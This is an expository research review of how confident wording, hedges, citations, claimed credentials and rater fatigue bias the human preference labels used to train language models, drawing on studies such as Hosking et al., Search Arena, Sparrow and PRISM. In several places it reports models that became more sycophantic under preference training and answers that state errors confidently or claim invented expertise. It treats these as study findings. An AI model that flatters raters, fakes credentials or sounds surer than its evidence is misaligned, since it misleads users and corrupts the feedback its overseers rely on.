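Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they used a hidden instruction to tell the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other answers had no such instruction. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained various kinds of error. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check for factual errors. The researchers also marked a subset themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

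The two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. For every 100 errors the researchers found in cautious answers, the crowd marked about 57, compared with 21 for ordinary answers and 9 for assertive ones. These ratios are rough, because the crowd may have marked errors in different answers than the researchers did.

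Some of the gap probably comes from how Hosking and colleagues combined the marks. They took the majority view of several crowd workers on each answer, so an error that only one worker noticed was not counted. That would lower the crowd's error figures for every style, though, so it can't easily explain why assertive answers came out best.

The researchers' own figures are less certain than they look. They marked only about 60 answers per style, so their rates for assertive and ordinary answers differ by about two errors. They also designed the experiment, so they are not ideal neutral experts. The crowd judged about 300 answers per style, and the difference between its rates for cautious and assertive answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

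Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table leaves refusals out, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and so had fewer facts to get wrong. This may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but it makes the crowd's higher rate even more surprising.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain what the crowd missed. The researchers found needless repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while the crowd found it in only 1.2%, although spotting repetition takes no special knowledge. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect how they judge each kind of error. In an earlier part of the study, crowd workers also marked an answer as less factual when it appeared under the wrong question, which made it irrelevant but didn't change whether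 it was true.

Technical language had a different effect. The researchers instructed the same models to write some answers like an expert, using long words and technical terms, and others as if for a child. The crowd found factual errors at similar rates in both (4.4% and 5.1%). The researchers found them in 18.6% of the technical answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, so the technical answers were, if anything, more accurate. Training raters to distrust technical vocabulary might therefore make their judgments worse.

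Other crowd workers in the study gave scores that, unlike error marks, are close to preference labels. They saw two answers at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive another group of raters found the answers, and 0.53 with how complex that group found the language. In the earlier part of the study, refusing a request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The correlations could also arise because good answers come across as assertive. Only the styles that Hosking and colleagues assigned avoid that problem, and their effect was modest, with assertive answers scoring slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers scoring worst.

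In an experiment with 594 participants (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, 2024), an authoritative style made people trust a chatbot more, while telling them that it could be wrong did not change their trust. If general warnings don't affect raters either, a line in the rating guidelines saying that models make mistakes is unlikely to offset the effect of a confident tone.

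### A dislike of doubt more than a taste for certainty

Raters could favour confident answers because they like confidence or because they dislike doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these explanations apart using four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, that had been used to train a public reward model. They searched the answers for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", and hedges, such as "I think it's".

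Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the answers that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, so raters did not favor them. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatically certain ones and 9% less often than plain statements. Plain statements also did slightly better than emphatic ones. These figures suggest that raters would tend to prefer "Don't stop suddenly" to "I'm not sure, but don't stop suddenly", and that adding "I'm absolutely certain" would not help.

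These differences are small, and the hedged answers may simply have been worse. But Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests why plain statements do so well. They asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's..." or "The answer is...". The participants could either rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was a plain statement, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was a hedge.

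People therefore seem to read the absence of doubt as confidence, so a model can sound sure without using any phrases that a search for boasts would catch. A rater who compares a plain answer with a hedged one may also think the first author is confident and the second doubtful, even if the first has no better grounds.

In a longer version of the game, people saw full answers, learned after each of 50 rounds whether the AI had been right, and scored points for relying on it correctly. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right choice 97% of the time. For another group, the AI stated five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. This group made the right choice in only 86% of the remaining rounds, although the AI's wording had become reliable again. A third group first saw the AI hedge five correct answers, and recovered to 98%.

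Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the worst-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so the exact percentages may overstate people's skill. The experiment does show that people can learn how much to trust an AI's wording if they get feedback. A lay rater who labels medical answers and never finds out which were right can't learn this way.

### The same hedge in another language

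How much doubt a hedge conveys also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the capitals task with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again seeing only the beginning of the AI's reply. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences in how trusting they were can't explain the results.

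Participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so a hedge in Japanese may be a weaker sign of what the speaker knows.

The language models also hedged more in Japanese than in English. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used to show how sure it was were hedges, while in English 96% expressed moderate or strong certainty. Japanese users discounted the extra hedges, which limited how much the hedges could protect them.

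Rathi and colleagues then estimated the chance that someone would accept a confident but wrong answer by multiplying the error rate of strongly worded answers by how often people relied on strong wording. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers on a test of academic knowledge were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese, which gives a chance of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people trust strong wording as much on an academic question as on a question about a capital city.

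The English reliance rate of 66% is well below the nearly 90% in Zhou and colleagues' study, which used a similar task but different people and phrases. Such rates evidently vary a lot with the setting. Both studies measured willingness to rely on an answer rather than a choice between two answers. Their main implication for preference labelling is that a hedging penalty estimated from English-speaking raters may be wrong for a multilingual dataset.

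### Confidence in real preference data

To find out how confident wording fares when people vote on whole answers, Findeis and colleagues applied their Feedback Forensics toolkit to three public datasets. Their main measure, called strength, combines how often two answers differ in a trait with how often the answer showing more of it wins:

strength = relevance × (2 × win share − 1)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which an AI model labels one answer as showing more of the trait. The win share is how often raters preferred that answer, excluding ties. Strength is 0 if raters ignore the trait. If the answers always differed in the trait, strength would be 1 if raters always preferred the one with more of it and −1 if they always preferred the other.

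In 43% of pairs from 10,000 English conversations on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, one answer made more confident statements than the other, and that answer won about 62% of the time. This gives a strength of 0.10. The table compares this with admitting limitations or uncertainty, and adds two other datasets. PRISM consists largely of conversations about values and controversial topics, and MultiPref has labels from both expert and non-expert raters. The win shares are calculated from the published agreement figures.

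| Dataset | More confident statements: strength | Win share | Admits limits more: strength | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +0.10 | 62% | −0.05 | 41% |
| PRISM | +0.10 | 61% | −0.01 | 48% |
| MultiPref | +0.06 | 65% | +0.01 | 53% |

Confident answers won about equally often in all three datasets. MultiPref has the lowest strength only because its answers differed in confidence less often (in 22% of pairs). A strength of 0.10 can therefore look negligible even when answers with the cue have a clear advantage in the pairs where it appears.

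Admitting limits made an answer clearly less likely to win only in the arena data. Refusals may explain part of this effect, since they often include a statement of what the model can't do. They won only about 12% of the arena pairs in which one answer refused and the other didn't. In PRISM, admitting limits made almost no difference, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that people in that dataset marked down refusals and AI disclaimers but hardly reacted to caution. Raters may not mind "I'm not sure how fast you should taper" if the rest of the answer is useful.

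These figures are correlations, and factual correctness has almost the same strength in the arena data (0.11). The AI model also tended to pick the same answers for both traits, though Findeis and colleagues suspect that it exaggerates this overlap. If the model labels an answer confident partly because the answer seems correct, some of the 62% reflects a preference for correct answers.

Confidence is also hard to measure. Two of the researchers agreed only 67% of the time on which of two answers was more confident, compared with 89% on which was longer-winded. Two AI models gave opposite results on whether GPT-5.1-Chat sounded more or less confident than GPT-4o, with strengths of +0.44 and −0.12. Any correction of preference labels for confidence would therefore rely on an unstable measure.

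In MultiPref, experts and non-experts labelled the same pairs of answers, so differences between the groups' labels can't come from differences in the answers. Both groups rewarded the same traits, but experts rewarded them slightly less. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels and 0.37 in both non-expert sets. For formal language, it was 0.10 and 0.11 among experts and 0.12 and 0.13 among non-experts, a difference that could be due to chance. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb.

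Expert raters also seem to favor confident wording. In a smaller analysis of 1,000 MultiPref pairs, confident statements had a strength of 0.21 among experts, more than three times the figure for all raters in the full dataset. However, the two analyses used different AI models to identify confident answers, so the gap doesn't show that experts like confidence more than other people do.

### Citations that don't support the claim

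References to other sources are rare in ordinary chat. The two answers differed in how many they had in only 5% of MultiPref pairs, and the answer with more won about 72% of the time. Systems that search the web cite sources in most answers, so researchers can use them to test whether raters reward the support a citation gives or just its presence.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected over 12,000 votes on search-augmented models in seven weeks. Members of the public asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models side by side and could vote for the better one. The researchers then included features of the answers in a Bradley-Terry regression. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length. Between otherwise equal answers, a one-unit lead in citations on the regression's normalised scale would give the answer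 with more citations about 55% of the votes.

For about 800 conversations, a language model opened the cited pages and checked whether each one supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost the same gain in votes as supporting ones. The coefficients were 0.273 for irrelevant citations and 0.285 for supporting ones, and either would raise an otherwise equal answer's share of the votes from 50% to about 57%.

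A sample of 800 conversations is too small to show that supporting and irrelevant citations have equal effects. Even on favourable assumptions, each coefficient has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so supporting citations could have a noticeably larger effect. The margin is still small enough that irrelevant citations probably had a positive association with votes.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so it doesn't establish that the citations themselves won those votes. Models that retrieved more from the web also cited more sources, and one model won more often with more retrieval than with less, perhaps because it found better information. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make the claim beside it false. For example, advice on tapering a beta-blocker may be sound even if the link beside it leads only to a hospital's home page.

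The type of source mattered too. After adjusting for the number of citations, the researchers found that answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better (coefficients of 0.057 to 0.073), and answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). This is not what a theory of deference to authority would predict. The researchers noticed that the Wikipedia articles cited in losing answers were often too broad for the question or out of date for news. Users seem to have paid some attention to whether a source suited their question, rather than just counting links.

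### Citations judged by researchers

On SciArena, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, the raters are researchers. They preferred answers whose cited papers supported the claims, whereas raters on Search Arena rewarded even irrelevant links.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, published in August 2026, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons with a mixed-effects regression. Answers with more diverse citations were 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while answers with a larger number of citations were 3.5 points less likely to win. The second result appears to contradict Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to get more votes.

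The two SciArena voting results are compatible because they concern different properties of the citations. A researcher can like accurate references and still dislike a long string of them. For example, an answer on beta-blockers that cites one guideline and one trial for its main claims may be more useful than one that cites nine papers after every sentence.

### What could reconcile the results

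Rater expertise is the most obvious difference between the platforms. A researcher may notice, without opening a familiar paper, that it doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and may recognise nine references as padding. Most members of the public can't do this for a medical paper. But Search Arena's users had the advantage of having written the questions, so they knew what they wanted from the answer. No group of raters judged both kinds of answer, so the two datasets can't be used to separate expertise from the other differences.

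Access to the sources could matter as much as expertise. A citation helps raters check an answer only if they open it and can read the source. In the experiment by Degachi and colleagues, two-thirds of participants never clicked a link, although the linked pages would have corrected a false statement. Researchers probably have better access to journals than the public and more practice finding the relevant passage. If public raters rarely open links, supporting and irrelevant citations look the same to them, so one would expect nearly equal coefficients.

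The questions also differed. Search Arena's users asked for recommendations, analyses and creative writing as well as facts, and only 19.3% of the prompts were simple factual lookups. With such varied prompts, a well-referenced answer may stand out from one that offers little evidence. Users who ask about scientific literature are asking for references too, so both answers probably have plenty and a few more add little. Within Search Arena, users' preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for factual lookups as for all prompts, and their preference for citations may vary similarly.

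Finally, the regressions may have measured different things. The SciArena reanalysis adjusts for content that only one of the two answers contains. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an answer with five extra citations usually also contains extra information that raises the rater's preference for it by 0.3, while the citations themselves are distracting and lower that preference by 0.1. A regression that leaves out the information would give the citations a coefficient of 0.2, while one that adjusts for it would give −0.1. Both would describe the same votes correctly, but only the second estimates the effect of adding links to a finished answer.

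This may explain the change of sign better than expertise does, because it doesn't require the raters to differ. It can't easily explain the reward for irrelevant citations, unless answers with many irrelevant links were also more informative. An experiment could settle the matter by showing researchers and lay raters the same answers, randomly assigned supporting links, irrelevant links or no links, and recording which links they open. Asking raters to check sources before voting could help if lay raters rewarded irrelevant links only when they didn't open them, but would do little if they rewarded them even after reading the page.

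### When confidence and citations are real evidence

A rater who can't check an answer may be right to prefer the confident one. When Zhou and colleagues told nine models from 2023 to say how sure they were on a multiple-choice test, answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. If a confident answer and a hedged one contradict each other, the calculation used earlier for the cardiologist and the forum poster gives odds of 0.53 × 0.68 to 0.47 × 0.32, or about 2.4 to 1, in favour of the confident one, so a rater who always chose it would be right 71% of the time. The same rater could only guess if developers removed all signs of confidence from the answers.

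How well confident wording indicates accuracy depends on the model. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, while two Llama models were about equally accurate however sure they sounded, so favoring their confident answers would not help a rater. Favoring confident answers can therefore improve the labels in one project and only add noise in another. Developers can find out which applies by testing the models in their own dataset on questions with known answers and comparing accuracy across wordings.

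Subtracting the average effect of confidence from the votes, as style control does for length, would remove too much. "Stopping suddenly can make your heart rate rebound" deserves its plain wording because the fact is well established and a patient might ignore a hedged warning. An invented tapering schedule in the same tone deserves a penalty, but the subtraction would take the same amount from both answers. It also would not reward the model for sounding surer about the rebound than about the schedule, even though that kind of difference is why people did so well in the game where the AI hedged only its wrong answers.

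Ratings should reward confidence when the answer is right and doubt when it is wrong. Raters can't do this alone if they miss most of the errors in assertive answers, so someone has to check the facts, at least for a sample. Giving raters a list of possible errors is easier and helps somewhat. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who went through such a list first gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. But the raters who missed so many factual errors in assertive answers used a similar list, so a checklist can't replace knowledge of the subject.

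Citations are easier to check automatically, because the only question is whether the cited page supports the claim. A developer could run a check like the one in Search Arena before collecting votes, and show raters which links failed it. Removing all citations would keep raters from seeing which answers a patient could verify. Supporting links have some value even if the rater never opens them, since the patient or the patient's doctor might.

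## How preference labels are collected and where source cues enter

A developer who collects preference labels decides whom to hire, what to tell them, what to show them and what to ask. Each decision helps determine which source cues can affect the labels. Suppose the two beta-blocker answers go through this process, one of them beginning "As a cardiologist with 20 years of experience". The protocols of InstructGPT, MultiPref, Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Sparrow give a good idea of what would happen to that credential. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) documents PRISM. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to answer factual questions.

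| Project | Raters | What a rater records |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 screened contractors | A score from 1 to 7 and yes/no flags for each answer, then a ranking |
| Sparrow | UK native English speakers with a degree | The best of several replies, or whether the chatbot broke a given rule |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | A slider position for each answer, from "Terrible" to "Perfect" |
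| MultiPref | 227 crowdworkers and subject experts | Which answer is more helpful, truthful and harmless, and which is better overall |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | A vote between two anonymous models' answers |

### Who the raters are

OpenAI screened its contractors on how well they recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts. It did not screen for knowledge of medicine or any other subject. Contractors chosen this way have much the same reason to rely on a credential as the lay readers in the persuasion experiments. DeepMind required its raters to have a degree, but it could be in any subject.

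MultiPref comes closer to testing how raters' knowledge affects their labels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. A rater with such a degree may be able to check the advice on tapering without relying on the author's career, but may never have prescribed the drug.

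Quality checks on raters can reinforce a source effect. Scale AI assessed its freelance raters for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, by mixing in items on which several trusted raters had already agreed. If the trusted raters had favoured answers with credentials, a freelancer who ignored the credentials would have looked less reliable. Screening raters for agreement with researchers has the same weakness.

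### What the instructions say

For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues made truthfulness the top priority, which gave raters a reason to mark down an answer that claimed an invented career. They could still favor a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, except in "high stakes" areas such as medical advice.

The same instructions allowed answers to include invented context if the task implied it, as in a request to write an email to Socrates. A rater could reasonably accept a claim to be a cardiologist if the user had asked the model to answer as one. But when the role comes from a hidden system prompt, the rater can't see that anyone asked for it.

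For borderline cases, raters were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This instruction could lower or raise their ratings of answers that claim expertise. A customer assistant who claims to be a cardiologist is odd, but a worried patient might still rather hear from one.

PRISM gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because Kirk and colleagues wanted people's own opinions. A rater who preferred an answer because it claimed a credential was therefore doing what the researchers had asked. Arena users also vote by whatever standard they choose. A developer who later used these ratings to teach a model medical accuracy would be treating them as judgments the raters never agreed to make.

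### What blinding hides

Blind rating keeps out author labels and model reputations. InstructGPT's raters saw headings such as "Output A". In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) took more precautions when they invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare four models on four topics. They called the models "Model A" and so on, reassigned the names for each topic and shuffled the models' positions on the screen. Without the reassignment, someone who had liked Model A's advice on work might have favoured Model A when the topic changed to emotional wellbeing.

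Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted, and discards votes from conversations in which a model revealed its identity. This rule would exclude votes on an answer in which the model named its developer, but not on one in which it claimed to be a cardiologist. It also wouldn't exclude votes from users who recognised a model by its usual layout or phrasing.

*PRISM-X* also suggests that the text of an answer still influences ratings when model names are hidden. Under those conditions, participants preferred two models that the researchers had trained on PRISM ratings to a generic model. The trained models had become more verbose, more sycophantic (readier to flatter or agree) and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people reward these traits in short evaluations. A professional manner may also win votes in blind comparisons.

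Length limits also affect whether claiming a credential helps an answer's ratings. PRISM instructed its models to keep answers to 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. The cardiologist's opening takes up eight of those words, so it would have to replace something useful, such as part of the list of warning signs. The missing content might then lower the answer's ratings as much as the credential raised them. With no limit, the answer could include the claim without leaving anything out.

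### What happens to ties

A rater may reasonably want to rate two answers as tied when they contain the same advice. InstructGPT's interface encouraged this, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training the reward model. Dropping ties can make a source effect much larger.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two beta-blocker answers. Sixty call it a tie, 25 choose the cardiologist's answer and 15 choose the other. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the cardiologist's answer gets 55% of the vote, which gives a source part of 0.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If the developer drops the ties, the cardiologist's answer gets 25 of 40 votes, or 62.5%, and the source part rises to 0.51. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but a reward model trained without the ties gives the credential more than twice as much weight.

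Dropping ties also magnifies differences in content. But there are few ties to drop when one answer is clearly better, so the exaggeration is greatest when the answers are nearly equal, which is also when a source cue has the most influence. Glaese and colleagues avoided this exaggeration in the parts of the Sparrow data where raters could declare a tie. They trained the reward model to give tied answers the same chance of being preferred. How ties are handled matters because they are common. About 26% of the labels in the MultiPref data that *ResponseRank* used were ties, and its training left them out.

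Projects that collect scores instead of choices have other problems. The raters for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* changed their standards as they got used to the improving model, so the same score could mean different things in different weeks. Coarse scales can also hide the effect of a cue. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, has raters score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) treats a one-point difference as a slight preference. If a credential raised a rater's opinion of an answer by a fifth of a point, the rater's score usually wouldn't change, but a forced choice between otherwise equal answers would reveal the effect.

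### One overall question or several

Raters who are asked only which answer is better must decide for themselves how much truth, usefulness and reassurance should count. MultiPref's raters gave an overall preference and also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. Researchers can therefore look for cases where a rater found two answers equal on all three criteria but still preferred one.

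*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares raters' separate judgments on each criterion with their overall preference. It applies a strict rule that picks an answer only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When the criteria conflict or all tie, the rule picks neither. A rater who still prefers one answer must be weighing the criteria in some personal way or responding to something outside them, possibly a source cue. It would be easy to test with the existing data whether confident wording or credential claims predict the winner among pairs that tied on every criterion.

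The test would miss cues that had also affected the separate judgments. An expert committee's name made the text on influenza vaccination seem more correct. A rater impressed by the cardiologist might likewise mark the answer as more truthful, so the source effect would look like a content effect.

Separate ratings of qualities such as correctness help little unless developers use them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only the overall preferences from MultiPref and only the helpfulness scores from another dataset, whose raters also scored correctness and verbosity. *ResponseRank* likewise evaluates its reward models on MultiPref's overall labels. This is reasonable for the methods these papers were testing, but a developer who did the same would be paying for correctness judgments without using them.

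Asking raters afterwards for their reasons probably does little to show whether source cues affected their choices. PRISM's participants rated how well their favourite answer had done on qualities such as factuality, and how important each quality had been in their choice. The two sets of ratings were closely related, but both were only weakly related to what the same people had called important before they started. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design could explain the mismatch. People may also have picked reasons that suited a choice they had already made, in which case few would say that the career of the answer's author had influenced them.

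### Sparrow's rule on medical authority

Glaese and colleagues replaced broad questions about harm with 23 short rules, one of which applies directly to the cardiologist example. It begins "Do not give an impression of medical authority or expertise". Under this rule, the chatbot may discuss general questions about biology and medicine, but it must not give medical advice and should suggest a doctor instead.

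Sparrow's medical rule uses one label for both claiming medical authority and giving medical advice. An answer that begins "As a cardiologist" breaks the rule even if only general biology follows. Sound, plainly worded advice on tapering a drug also breaks it, even if the answer claims no expertise. A developer who looked only at the labels could not tell whether raters had objected to the credential or the advice, and a model trained on them might learn to withhold both. Another Sparrow rule is more precise about persona. It forbids the chatbot to pretend to have a human identity or life history, so claiming twenty years of work on a ward would clearly break it.

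To collect the labels, Glaese and colleagues showed a rater one rule, asked them to steer the chatbot into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. Raters found violations in 19% of 1,168 ratings for the medical rule and 33% of 2,476 ratings for the rule against posing as human. These figures don't show how often a chatbot would break these rules in ordinary use, because most participants were trying to make it break them.

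Specific rules also made raters more consistent. Two people rated each of about 1,000 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken a single general rule against harmful statements. When raters tested only the general rule, they seldom tried to get financial advice from the chatbot, even though their instructions listed it as an example of harm. Raters told only to penalise misleading answers might similarly never think about invented credentials.

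Two raters can agree that a wrong answer is fine, so consistent ratings aren't necessarily accurate. Rules may help more by keeping each judgment separate until the developer decides how to use it. Sparrow's training score added a preference score to an average of the rule scores, so a reply that raters liked could still lose points for pretending to be human. For medical answers, a developer could also ask separately whether the answer claims training or experience, whether it gives advice about this patient, and whether the advice is correct. The developer could then penalize a false claim of expertise without penalizing good tapering advice.

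### What raters believe about the model

Raters who never see a model's name still know that they are judging an AI, and have opinions about what AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these opinions affect preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car rather than chat answers. In each pair, one video showed the car driving faster with less room for error, and the other showed it driving more cautiously. Beforehand, a random third of participants watched the car drive well, another third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched neither.

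People who had seen the crashes favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a random member of the crash group would be more cautious than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, so the study doesn't show whether the crashes made people warier or the good driving made them bolder.

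The evidence is also weaker than the original sample of 259 suggests. The final analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Dandekar and colleagues excluded many participants for failing attention checks, which required them to strongly prefer good driving to crashing or running a red light. Excluding people after they had seen the different videos could have made the groups less comparable.

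Something similar could happen in chat. A rater who has just seen a chatbot invent a drug might prefer "ask your doctor" to a detailed tapering schedule, while a rater with more faith in AI might prefer the schedule. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current model's behaviour, and warn that a flattering selection would be manipulation. In three of the four settings they simulated, the trained agent did best when the simulated rater had an accurate view of how error-prone the agent was.

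Raters probably would not form the right idea by themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment with 420 students, the AI was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

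When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, 67% gave in to the AI that had been right so far and 21% to the one that had been wrong. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make students less likely to give in. The figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but the two were about equally persuasive on the last question, where students had initially been unsure.

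Most preference raters work without feedback, so they may go on trusting a model that is often wrong. But they see a second answer that may contradict the first, a safeguard that the 420 students in the experiment lacked. They also usually read finished text rather than argue with the model. In the experiment, a bare hint from the AI changed far fewer answers than a conversation did (17% against 42%). PRISM and arena users hold conversations, so their situation is closer to that of the students.

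Blinding raters by making "Model A" a different model each time prevents them from giving a model more credit than it deserves because of its good reputation, but it also keeps them from learning to distrust a bad model.

### When raters learn which answer is right

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to other cues once they know whether an answer is correct. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a beta-blocker. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount. Some screenshots also showed a label or percentage for the AI's confidence, or icons for its sources.

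Participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, respectively. The kind of indicator had a small but significant effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer had been correct and asked about trust again. The differences between indicators were no longer significant, while the gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations.

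The result is less surprising than it looks from those numbers. The second set of questions began with a reminder of whether the answer was correct, which practically told people to base their rating on correctness. The comparison between indicators also averaged over versions that expressed high and low confidence. These may have had opposite effects, so a "high confidence" label could have had a larger effect than the averages show. None of the indicators described an author's expertise, so applying the result to credentials takes some guesswork.

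Still, it is a good reason to give raters an answer key where one exists. A rater who knows that 500 mg is the wrong dose is unlikely to choose it because a cardiologist supposedly recommended it. The key would help little with the two original beta-blocker answers, because both are correct and the credential could still determine which one raters choose.

Raters who see the answer key before voting give a better label on that question, and those who see it afterwards get the feedback that Jones's students needed. Sparrow's raters got a little of this feedback in training, when they completed five to ten practice tasks and then saw the correct choice with an explanation. It would be easy to add a practice task in which the expert-sounding answer is the wrong one.

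### The cost of checking

Ordinary labelling leaves little time to look anything up. PRISM paid £9 an hour, and its participants took 70 minutes on average to fill in a survey, write their own messages and give nearly 50 ratings each. Even if the survey and the writing had taken no time, that would leave less than a minute and a half, and a little over 20 pence, for each rating.

If checking a medical answer properly takes ten minutes and a physician charges £90 an hour (both figures are made up), each answer costs £15 to check and each pair £30. Checking 10,000 comparisons would then cost £300,000, while checking a sample of 500 would cost £15,000. The sample leaves the other 9,500 labels unchecked, but it can show how often lay raters chose a wrong answer and whether they did so more when that answer claimed a credential. Glaese and colleagues checked 200 conversations themselves, half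 of them with Sparrow, and judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

Answers are easier to check when the evidence is on the screen. Sparrow's interface showed an excerpt from a web page beside the answer, and raters said whether the excerpt supported the answer before they chose a reply. They judged 78% of the answers with evidence to be both supported and plausible. Glaese and colleagues point out that such answers can still be false, since the page may be wrong. The excerpt could itself be a source cue if it comes from a famous hospital's website.

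Physicians cost more than crowdworkers and are harder to find, and cues can also influence their ratings. Findeis and colleagues found that expert raters in MultiPref also tended to choose confident answers. It seems best to use physicians where lay raters cannot judge the content, and to hide author labels from the physicians as well.

### Tired and distressed raters

Raters may check answers less carefully as they tire over the day. Since people rely more on sources when they put in less effort, tired raters might also give credentials more weight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how to look for such changes. Its main concern is that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no rater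 data of its own.

Their model for how such a state affects the votes is simple:

observed share = normal share + f × δ

Here f is the fraction of votes that raters cast in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the share. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the cardiologist's credential has an effect of 0.2 on fresh raters and 0.6 on tired ones. Fresh raters would choose the cardiologist's answer 55.0% of the time and tired raters 64.6%, so δ is 9.6 percentage points. If tired raters cast a fifth of the votes, the observed share is 56.9%, and the source part rises from 0.2 to 0.28. Collecting more votes would not lower it, because tired raters would cast the same fraction of the extra votes.

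Developers rarely record how raters feel, but they often have timestamps. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using these to calculate elapsed session time and break lengths, and counting the distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. An auditor would check whether preferences drift over a session after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. If they don't, the hypothesis loses support. Developers can take some precautions without an audit. For example, Glaese and colleagues set a limit of five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue when raters reviewed old conversations.

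For credentials, an experiment would be more convincing than an audit. The developer could run the swap design with the cardiologist's credential and compare the source part between the first and second halves of a session. Detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 would take a little over 200 independent votes for each position of the credential in each half, and detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would take about 3,300.

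## AI judges and source cues

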